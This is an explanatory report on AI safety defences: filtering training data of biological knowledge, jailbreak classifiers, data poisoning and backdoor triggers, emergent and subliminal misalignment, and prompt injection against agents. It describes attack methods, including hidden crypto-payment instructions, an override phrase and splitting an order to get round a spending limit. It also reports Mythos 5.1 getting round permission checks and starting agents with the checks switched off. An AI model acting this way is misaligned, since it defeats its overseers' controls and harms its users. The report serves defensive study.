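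Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so an otherwise harmless article could lose one dangerous passage and keep the rest. They used medicine as a stand-in for weapons knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the computing power to match their largest token-filtered model on medical text. It needed about 1/30 to match the document-filtered model, so removing tokens held the model back far more. Both methods worked better as models grew.

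Rathi and Radford found that their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones did. For medicine, this counters the concern that filtering might leave a model unable to recognise the dangerous topics it should refuse to discuss.

Maiwald and colleagues tested protein models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins. Scientists use these models to design new proteins, but someone might misuse them to design a more dangerous virus. For this reason, the developers of two open biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left many viral sequences out of the training data.

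The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99 per cent as much for other proteins. Most of the loss came from one virus family, the retroviruses, and predictions for some others were almost unaffected, so a developer can't assume that removing all viral data protects equally against all viruses.

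Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing time. The researchers took their sequences from an existing scientific database, so the cost of collecting data is a weaker barrier here than for text. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) mentions a call by over 100 scientists for stricter limits on the sensitive biological data that developers can use for AI training. Such controls could make the missing data harder to get, but they wouldn't remove copies that people already have.

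### Screening requests and replies

Developers can also screen requests and replies while the model is running. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers do this using a written list of what is allowed and forbidden, called a constitution. It allows help with college chemistry homework, for example, but forbids help with making chemical weapons. Developers use language models to generate many artificial examples from these rules, then train the classifiers on them. In the original design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), one classifier read the user's request and another read the reply as the model wrote it, so the system could stop a reply partway through.

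The classifiers are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get help that a model was trained to refuse. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. It also added 23.7 per cent to computing costs and raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. Participants in a public contest with rewards found one universal jailbreak, a method that works across many dangerous questions.

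It judged requests and replies separately, so it could miss a harmful reply that looked innocent without the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore used a single classifier that reads both. This was more robust but took 50% more compute, so they put a less compute-intensive check in front of it.

The cheap check in the final version is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model already computes while writing. At each token it calculates

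*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*a* + *b*)),

where *a* is the list of the model's internal values, *w* and *b* come from training, and *p* is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. The system averages recent scores before it acts, so one odd word does not stop a reply. If the score passes a threshold, as it did for about 5.5 per cent of traffic, a separate classifier reads the exchange and the system combines the two results.

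Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted a weakness as serious if it produced answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
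| One classifier reading both | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

(The first row is a newer build of the 2025 design, so its refusal rate differs from the original's.)

The final design adds only about 1 per cent to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, a large Anthropic model. It clearly costs less than the first design, but whether it is more robust is less certain. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on it and found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. At the first design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but would still have had about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none.

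No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final design. Experts working outside the reward programme found some for the third design, using automated tools and substantial effort. Disguising a request gives some extra protection because it often makes the answers worse. A model's accuracy on hard science questions fell from 74 to 32 per cent under one disguise but only to 49 per cent under another, so attackers may find methods that reduce accuracy less.

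A refusal rate of 0.05 per cent means 5,000 refusals a day on a service with 10 million daily requests. These refusals would not be spread evenly among users. If virologists sent one in every thousand requests and received half of the refusals, the system would refuse a quarter of their requests.

### Knowledge with good and bad uses

Much of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning it helps with both good and harmful work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the germ the vaccine protects against. A request for help with either could look much like a request from an attacker.

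Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology requests blocked. When a classifier detects such a request, Opus 5, a less capable model, answers it instead. In August 2026, the company rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced these switches by about 85 per cent in its tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

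Developers can relax screening for people whose identity and work they have checked. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* requires applicants to prove who they are, which organisation they belong to, and that their research fits its mission. OpenAI's *Life sciences access* form adds a check of government identity documents. Anthropic offers a small number of trusted partners Mythos 5, a second configuration of the model behind Fable 5 with the relevant safeguards lifted.

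Identity checks provide information that is missing from the request, but they can't reveal what an approved scientist will do later, and someone may steal an approved account. They also favour established institutions. OpenAI limits its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* to selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company, and acknowledges that standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some legitimate researchers. A student or a small laboratory may have no way to avoid that friction.

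Filtering training data can't distinguish between users, because everyone gets the same model. A developer that wanted one version for vaccine laboratories and another for the public would have to train two models. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a possible alternative called GRAM, which the company developed with AE Studio. GRAM adds a removable group of artificial neurons for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, only the virology group changes, and the developer can later delete that group or keep it for approved users. With four subjects, one training run yields 2⁴ = 16 possible versions.

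In tests on models with up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group worked about as well as filtering. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its products, and warns that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement for hosted models, where a company filters the training data and gives approved users a database of the missing material. The filtered model's ability to use supplied information would then be an advantage.

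### Hosted models and open-weight models

A hosted model runs on computers that its provider controls, so every request passes through the provider's screening. The provider can change the rules within weeks, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, and can suspend an account. Filtering the training data adds a second layer of protection, because someone who gets past the classifiers may still find that the model doesn't have the answer. But it is a poor substitute for screening, since fixing a mistake in the filter may require retraining the model.

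Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run a private copy without the classifiers, and remove the refusal training with a little fine-tuning. A cloud company that hosts the model can still screen its customers, but the developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

Filtering is therefore much more valuable for open-weight models. It remains in place after release, so an attacker has to find suitable data and do some technical work. But the computing time costs the attacker only $50 to $80, so filtering mainly stops people who lack the skill or the data. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien, who led the filtering research, writes that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight safety and worries that companies are treating it as a robust solution.

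Developers of open-weight models still have good reason to filter training data. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that such models tended to lag only six to twelve months behind closed ones. If that gap holds, screening requests to a hosted model delays wide access to a dangerous ability by about a year, unless open-weight developers keep the ability out of their models or decide not to release them.

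### Agents that search the web

An agent with a search tool can find much of what a filter removed from its training data. In the *Deep Ignorance* test, researchers put the right abstract in the model's input, but an agent could find it without their help if the paper is online. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model adds little in such cases, because a person could run the same search.

That argument was more persuasive for the models they trained than it is for today's best models. Finding a paper is only part of the work, and a capable model can also explain it, combine it with others and help when an experiment fails. Anthropic's assessments found that Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities unavailable elsewhere. Removing facts from such a model's training data would leave much of its ability to reason about biology intact.

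Screening adapts better to agents because a provider can check the final reply wherever the information came from. The provider could also check the pages an agent fetches, which may be necessary anyway because they can contain hostile instructions. But an agent may spread a task over hundreds of small steps that can each look like ordinary research. According to OpenAI's 2025 *ChatGPT agent* documentation, the company applied its safeguards for high biological and chemical risk to that agent as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help someone cause serious harm.

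### What developers reported in 2026

OpenAI reports using both approaches. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treats all three models in that family as high-risk in biology and chemistry. The online version, *GPT-5.6*, adds that the company uses safety classifiers and personal-information filters on its training data. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes classifiers on the running system and a model trained to refuse more kinds of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. Its section on training data is much less specific and names only personal information as something the filtering reduces.

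Anthropic's account of GRAM, dated July 2026 on the company's alignment blog, describes classifiers and refusal training as the way companies limit access today, and filtering as earlier research. The company's documents on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also emphasise screening and approved access.

OpenAI has reported filtering the pretraining data of one open-weight release, especially for hazardous biosecurity knowledge, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). But EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* summary noted in 2025 that no developer had described how it filtered data, how much it removed, or how much difference the filtering made. Stella Biderman, who conceived the *Deep Ignorance* study, told Fortune that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining.

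This secrecy matters more for filtering than for screening. An outside tester can send a hosted model thousands of requests and count how many dangerous ones get through. But if the model fails to answer, the tester can't easily tell whether the developer removed the knowledge or only trained the model to withhold it. Measuring a filter's effect requires an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, and for the largest models only the developer could afford to train one.

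## Poisoned training data and behaviour that only some inputs reveal

Training data can also contain examples that someone planted to change how a model behaves. This data poisoning can teach a model a false claim, for example about a vaccine, which then affects its answers to anyone who asks about the subject. It can also teach the model to behave normally except when an input contains a trigger, a pattern such as an odd phrase.

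Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so even many clean examples do little to correct the planted response. Clean data does more to counter a false belief, because it includes documents on the same subject that contradict it.

Ordinary tests can miss a trigger because they don't include it. If a trigger phrase appears in one request in ten million, a test of 10,000 random requests has a 0.1 per cent chance of including it.

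### How many planted documents it takes

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 documents that paired a trigger with gibberish through the training text. They trained 72 models in total, including repeats and runs with different amounts of clean text. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

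At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough but 100 were too few. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's, so the largest model's extra clean text did not protect it.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. The model also refused when a phrase merely resembled the trigger, so a tester who guessed almost the right phrase would not see the problem.

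Souly and colleagues chose gibberish as the planted response because they could measure it during pretraining, but it is fairly harmless and easy to notice. They did not test models above 13 billion parameters or more complicated behaviour, such as an agent misusing a tool. They also say plainly that they did not test whether a response planted in pretraining survives realistic safety training, although *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites their study as evidence that it does.

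Other evidence on whether planted responses survive further training is mixed. When Souly and colleagues planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the response. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), training on clean data about people's preferences switched off a response planted in an earlier stage of fine-tuning. But Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that some planted responses survived safety training, and that larger models were more likely to retain them.

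### False medical claims

Alber and colleagues (2025) planted false claims in training data instead of a trigger. They replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001 per cent) with vaccine misinformation from 2,000 articles, according to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8 per cent. TechSpot reports that more than 7 per cent of answers contained incorrect information at that level of poisoning, and that the poisoned models also produced more harmful content on medical subjects the attack had not targeted.

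*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks. The benchmarks probably missed the harm because they mostly have the model choose between exam answers, while the harm appeared in text that the model wrote freely. Missing this harm is more worrying than missing a secret phrase, because patients often ask about vaccines.

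Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles. That is 20 times as many articles for 20 times as much text, so the estimate assumes that the attack's success depends on the share of text that is poisoned. If the result from Souly and colleagues also holds for false beliefs, far fewer articles would be enough. It may not hold, because a larger corpus also contains more articles with accurate information about vaccines, but hardly any more examples of a secret trigger.

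The researchers also tested a defence that checks the model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of medical facts stored as links such as "this drug treats that disease". Software extracts the claims in an answer and looks for each one in the graph. Artsi and colleagues report that the defence caught 91.9 per cent of harmful passages and that about four in five of the passages it flagged were harmful.

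That second figure would probably be lower in use, where harmful passages are rarer. If half the test passages were harmful, the check wrongly flagged about 23 per cent of the harmless ones. At that rate, if only one passage in 100 were harmful, about 4 per cent of its warnings would be right. A hospital could still use the check to make the model try again, but could not ask a doctor to read every flagged answer.

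### Traits that pass through clean-looking data

Training data can change a model's behaviour even when it contains nothing false or suspicious. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with, for example, cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes began to name cats as its favourite animal. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that the same thing happened with computer code and written reasoning.

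Cloud and colleagues explained this by the parameters that the two models share at the start. In a simplified version of the argument, the student begins with parameters *θ*₀, and the teacher has *θ*₀ + *Δ*, where *Δ* is the small change that gave it the trait. For any input, let *J* be the matrix of how much each output changes with each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *JΔ*. If training reduces the squared difference, the student's first step is proportional to *J*ᵀ*JΔ*, and the part of that step in the direction of *Δ* is proportional to

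*Δ*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*JΔ* = ‖*JΔ*‖² ≥ 0.

This can't be negative, so the first step never moves the student away from the teacher's trait, whatever the input is about. This guarantee doesn't apply if the models start from different parameters, and Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect between such models.

Researchers later found that the effect can cross between unrelated models, but it is usually much weaker. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained student models on number sequences from teachers that preferred a particular animal. They used two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo, and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

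| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median rise in preference in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

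A developer who uses a teacher unrelated to the student therefore lowers the risk but does not remove it. In one run, the preference rose by 61 points even though the teacher and student had different starting parameters and data order.

Editing the data is not a reliable defence either. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the effect. But when Tang and colleagues replaced every number with a random one, keeping only the teacher's overall frequencies, 40 to 92 per cent of the effect remained in Pythia and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found strong transfer through accurate paraphrases for two of the five traits it tested, despite strict content filtering.

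Most of these experiments concern favourite animals in small models, so they provide little evidence about how easily a dangerous trait would pass between large ones. Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters, but Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they trained all of a model's parameters.

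### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The models then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, including a claim that AIs should enslave humans and a suggestion that a user poison her husband. The researchers named this emergent misalignment. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the models gave clearly misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions, and 5.9 per cent on a larger set.

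The model differed from a jailbroken one because it still refused most harmful requests, so a test that counted refusals would have missed the problem. Models trained on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did models trained on the same flawed code in examples where the user had a good reason to ask for it.

In a talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, the co-author Owain Evans described a version in which the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger was present. The model's broader misbehaviour also appeared only with the trigger. Evans suggests that training makes the model slightly more malicious at each step because a malicious assistant would be more likely to write such code. When all the examples are bad, nothing in the data counteracts this.

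According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the cause is still contested, and the measured rate changes substantially with the judge that scores the answers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. In most cases, stopping the fine-tuning early avoided it while keeping over 90 per cent of the model's performance on the intended task.

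Ordinary features of a request can also act as triggers, even if nobody planted them, which is a more serious problem for testers. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes. Of these, 20 per cent were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but it gave them 8.7 per cent of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

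They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. With 20 per cent insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, but 22.3 per cent of the time when told to format its answers as Python code. Training a misaligned model on 10,000 good conversations cut the rate with the formatting instructions to 0.41 per cent, still ten times the rate without them.

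Some developers use inoculation prompting, which adds to the training examples an instruction that makes the bad behaviour acceptable. This makes the model less likely to become malicious in general. Dubiński and colleagues found that it also hid some of the problem, because the added instruction could become a trigger. In one experiment, an instruction with the opposite meaning also worked as a trigger.

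### Records of origin and filters

A provenance record shows where a piece of training data came from, who or what produced it, when the developer collected it, and how it has been changed since. If a developer discovers that a contractor planted examples in a fine-tuning set, it can use good records to find the contractor's other work and every model trained on that work. Without such records, the developer may have to treat the whole data set as suspect.

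A record of where data came from does not show whether the data are safe. Scans altered by a hospital employee still come from a legitimate source, and a web page's address doesn't show who last edited it. Abtahi (2026) notes in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* that hospital archives often have no provenance tracking.

Provenance records are most useful against subliminal learning, because the name of the model that generated the data may be the only visible warning. Recording that model's own training data would also help. Tang and colleagues trained two sets of teacher models that were about equally fond of bears but passed on the preference to very different degrees, depending on where it appeared in their training documents. Testing the teachers' behaviour would not have predicted this difference. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*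 found that a trait can also persist through several models, each trained on the previous one's output, so the record may have to go back several generations.

Content filters work best when the planted material is visibly bad. They could remove the gibberish in the Souly experiment or scan code for known security flaws, and a fact-checker could remove some false medical articles. Filters would find little in a list of numbers. Souly and colleagues also cite a method that teaches a model a response that never appears in the training text, so even a perfect search for the response would not rule out poisoning.

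A company that builds on another firm's model can ask for the records, but it can't run the filters itself.

### Model audits and checks in use

An auditor can try to find a trigger by testing many inputs, but even a two-word phrase drawn from a list of 50,000 words has 2.5 billion possibilities. *ContextBench* (2025) includes models for practising this search. Some respond to a password, and one responds to any mention of events after a certain date. A model with a date trigger could pass every test before release and start misbehaving when users ask about the following year's news.

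Auditors have a better chance of detecting conditional misalignment, because its triggers resemble the training data. If they can see that a model learned from flawed Python code, they can put their ordinary safety questions in that format. An outside auditor without the data would have to guess the format. This is a good reason to give safety inspectors access to fine-tuning data, which the public summary required by the AI Act does not provide. After subliminal learning, auditors should also test for traits related to the teacher's, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that these can also pass to the student.

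Developers can also examine the model's internal activity. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a pattern linked to misalignment and blocked it throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size left them at 27.5 per cent. However, the researchers already knew which behaviour they were looking for, unlike an auditor searching for an unknown trigger.

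Once a model is in use, the provider can block a trigger it knows about. To find unknown triggers, *Probe before You Talk* (2025) adds a harmful test question to each request. A model normally refuses this question but answers it if the user's request contains a trigger that switches off refusals, which exposes the trigger. This check would not catch a trigger that makes a model misread a scan or praise a product, because the model would still refuse the test question.

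Input checks can't do much about false claims a model has learned from poisoned data, since a sincere question about vaccines is enough to elicit them. The provider has to check the model's answers instead, as Alber and colleagues did. The provider can also limit what an agent may do, so that a planted response the tests missed has less effect. Article 15 of the AI Act lets the provider choose among all these methods.

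### Privacy law and detection in hospitals

Abtahi argues that privacy law can make data poisoning in health care harder to detect. Each altered record may look normal alone, so finding a pattern can require comparing records from many patients and several hospitals. The US health privacy law, HIPAA, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation both set conditions on such comparisons. Hospitals can meet these conditions, but Abtahi says most avoid large-scale searches of identifiable records for fear of breaking the rules.

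Federated learning creates a similar conflict. Hospitals can train a shared model by sending changes to its parameters instead of patient records. This protects patients' privacy but prevents the other hospitals from inspecting the data behind a suspicious change.

Abtahi estimates that detecting poisoning would commonly take 6 to 12 months. That figure is an expert judgement based on hypothetical attacks, since the study documents no real case in a hospital. It also doesn't separate delays caused by privacy law from those caused by the difficulty of noticing poisoning. Abtahi acknowledges that both laws allow some processing for security or health care operations, and calls the difficulties "operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers".

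Clearer permission would therefore probably help more than weaker privacy rules. Lawmakers could extend the AI Act's Article 4a, which now covers only bias checks, to security checks.

Abtahi also proposes a check that requires less record sharing. A hospital would run models from several vendors on the same patients and investigate when one began to disagree with the others, especially about one group of patients. Nobody has yet tested this or worked out its cost. Expert radiologists disagree on about 3 to 5 per cent of cases. If models did the same, a hospital with 1,000 scans a day would see 30 to 50 disagreements a day even if no model was poisoned. The comparison would also fail if the vendors had all built on the same poisoned model.

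## Agents that act on live data

A developer could remove every poisoned document from a model's training data and still release an agent that does harm. Agents act on web pages, emails and messages, many of them written after training has ended. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, gives the model's knowledge cutoff as June 2026, so no check on its training data could have covered a page published in October.

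### From a request to a purchase

Suppose a café owner tells an agent to order a new dishwasher drain pump for no more than £60. The agent works in the same loop as the email agent described earlier, so everything it opens is added to the model's input. It searches the web, picks a parts shop and opens a page that lists the pump at £48, in stock and compatible with the café's dishwasher. The model then outputs an order with a part number, a price and a delivery address, and the software sends it.

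Training fixed the parameters *θ* in *y* = *f*(*x*; *θ*) months earlier, while the shop's page is part of the input *x*. Good training data can make the model better at reading shop pages in general, but it cannot show whether this page is accurate or who last edited it, and the shop may change the page an hour later.

The page might contain a prompt injection, such as hidden text telling the agent to pay a "verification fee" to a cryptocurrency wallet. Or it might contain no instructions but list a pump that doesn't fit. If the agent shares notes with other agents, it could also pick up bad behavior, for example by reading that one of them got round a spending limit by splitting an order in two.

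A detector that looks for commands might catch the hidden text, but it would not flag a wrong part number or another agent's accurate account of a trick that worked.

### Why models obey text they read

Older software had a similar weakness called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a name. Programmers can prevent this by marking which part of a query is data, so that the database never runs that part as a command. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why the same fix doesn't work for language models. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far, and nothing inside it enforces a boundary between instructions and data. Developers can train a model to treat the two differently, but that only makes it less likely to follow instructions in the data.

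David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A deputy here is a program with powers that an outsider lacks, such as access to the café's bank card. The outsider tries to trick the program into using those powers.

The security company Zscaler found that attackers had hidden text on live websites to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. Criminals are also developing tools for these attacks, according to Underhill (2026) in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*.

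Finding a trap on a website does not show that any agent fell into it, but researchers keep breaking real products. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. Their targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, and an agent's stored memory.

### How exposure adds up

If each hostile item has a probability *p* of succeeding, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* items is

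1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each hostile item has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, 100 items give about a 10 per cent chance of at least one success, 1,000 give about 63 per cent, and 3,000 give about 95 per cent.

The more agents an organisation runs, the sooner it will encounter 1,000 hostile items. Suppose each agent reads 200 emails and web pages a day, and one in 10,000 is hostile. A single agent would take about 137 years to encounter 1,000 hostile items, while a company with 50,000 agents would encounter that many every day.

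Repeated attacks on the same model are not independent. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one success reached only 78.6 per cent after 200 attempts, whereas 20 independent attempts would have given 98 per cent. This is probably because nearly every attempt failed in some test scenarios, while early attempts succeeded in others. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

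Dependence can also make the worst case much worse. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes. Suppose the agents reading those inboxes all run the same model, and the attack has a one in a thousand chance of always working on that model and otherwise never works. The expected number of compromised agents is still one, but the attack will compromise either all thousand agents or none.

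### How well training makes a model resist

Developers can defend an agent against malicious deployment inputs by including attacks in its training data and training it to continue with the user's task, as OpenAI did for its Atlas browser agent.

One test of the result is a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with several model developers and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Gray Swan ran public contests in which people attacked AI agents, and kept 1,804 attacks that worked on many models. The attacks cover 37 scenarios in which an attacker tries to make an agent leak private data, delete files or send money. Anthropic reports that attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 0.1 per cent of cases with one attempt and 1.0 per cent with 15. With 15 attempts, the rate was 4.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 9.2 per cent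 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another developer. Most of the others were between 24 and 53 per cent.

Anthropic reports results for these attacks only on models that the contestants had not attacked directly. The attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can adapt. For a harder test, Gray Swan used Shade, an automated attacker that learns from its failures. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios and then gave it 200 attempts at each of them. Anthropic also tested agents that operate a computer through its screen and agents that use a browser.

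The table shows the results for Fable 5.1 with and without extra safeguards. In the coding and computer tests, the safeguards were probes that inspect each tool result for text resembling an injected instruction. The browser test added a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

| Test | Attempts | Success without extra safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first version of Shade | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 9.26% (at least once in 31 scenarios) | 2.05% (18 scenarios) |
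| Coding, stronger version | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87% (38 scenarios) | 12.80% (36 scenarios) |
| Operating a computer | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07% (2 scenarios) | 0.07% (2 scenarios) |
| Browsing | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64% (10 scenarios) | 0% |

The first two rows cover the same model and scenarios, so the sixfold difference comes from the attacker. A low success rate therefore means little unless the developer also explains how hard the attacker tried. Anthropic considers the stronger test deliberately generous to the attacker, since real attackers usually don't know the exact setting and risk detection with every failed attempt.

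The 56.87 per cent figure is also partly due to another safeguard. When Anthropic's classifier for dangerous cybersecurity content blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened to about 64 per cent of requests in the stronger coding test. Every successful attack went through Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This suggests that training can be very effective, but the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous attacks, and Fable 5.1 might have done worse on those.

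Newer or more capable models are not always more resistant. In the same test, the stronger Shade succeeded in 90.93 per cent of attempts against Opus 5 but 19.47 per cent against Sonnet 5, with both models using extended reasoning. These figures compare whole models, so they cannot isolate the effect of training a model on attacks.

### Detectors, permissions and human approval

A detector checks incoming text before the model acts on it. The simplest kind searches for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". David C warns against relying on it because an attacker can reword a command in endless ways. Anthropic's probes do better, cutting the stronger Shade's success rate by more than three quarters. Even so, at least one attempt got through in 36 of the 40 scenarios, and one is enough for a persistent attacker.

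The browser result is better because an attack has to pass two checks, one on the incoming text and one on the outgoing action. No attack succeeded in 1,100 attempts, but those attempts covered only 110 scenarios. By the same arithmetic as in the Utah example, up to about 3 per cent of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable. Anthropic had also developed the attacks against an earlier model, Opus 4.7, so the attacks were not tailored to the new defences.

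Restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage when an attack gets past the model. David C recommends a rule from a discussion between two software developers that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent that reads email from strangers would then lose access to any tool that a stranger should not control. The strictest limit is no connection at all, which Anthropic chose for its internal evaluations in October 2026.

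The café's agent shows the difficulty with this rule. A stranger's web page should not be able to make the agent spend the café's money, but the owner wants the agent to buy something based on that page.

*The Same Zero* (2026) measures this conflict on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does ordinary office tasks while reading data containing planted instructions. The test used the banking tasks and the model DeepSeek-chat, with 576 attacked runs for each defence.

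| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 86.6% |
| Stricter wording in the model's instructions | 1.9% | 87.7% |
| Check on the target of each tool call | 0.5% | 79.7% |
| Filter that removes tools the task seems not to need | 0% | 25.0% |

The tool filter stopped every attack but left the agent unable to do most of its work. The check on targets was a better compromise, though three attacks got past it, and all three changed the user's password. Its list of fields also included "recipient" and "email" but missed "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", the names AgentDojo's email tool uses. Whoever writes permission rules has to know each tool in that much detail.

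An agent can also ask its user before it acts. If the café's agent asked before each of 30 commands, the owner would soon approve them without reading them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) proposes letting an agent read open data after only a basic check. Changes to the user's own files would need a light confirmation if they involved untrusted data, and payments and outgoing emails would need stronger approval. The owner would then approve only the final order.

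Ordinary software outside the model has to enforce that approval, because an approval step can't restrain an agent that can switch it off. While monitoring internal use of Mythos 5.1, a version of Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around broken permission checks. In very rare cases it started further agents with the checks switched off. These incidents occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task.

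### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning. It prevents the model that makes decisions from reading untrusted text, rather than trying to make the model better at recognising attacks.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the design with an agent that has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him a message about a meeting. The user's request goes to a *privileged* model, which has not seen the chat at this point. This model writes the whole plan as a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends the message.

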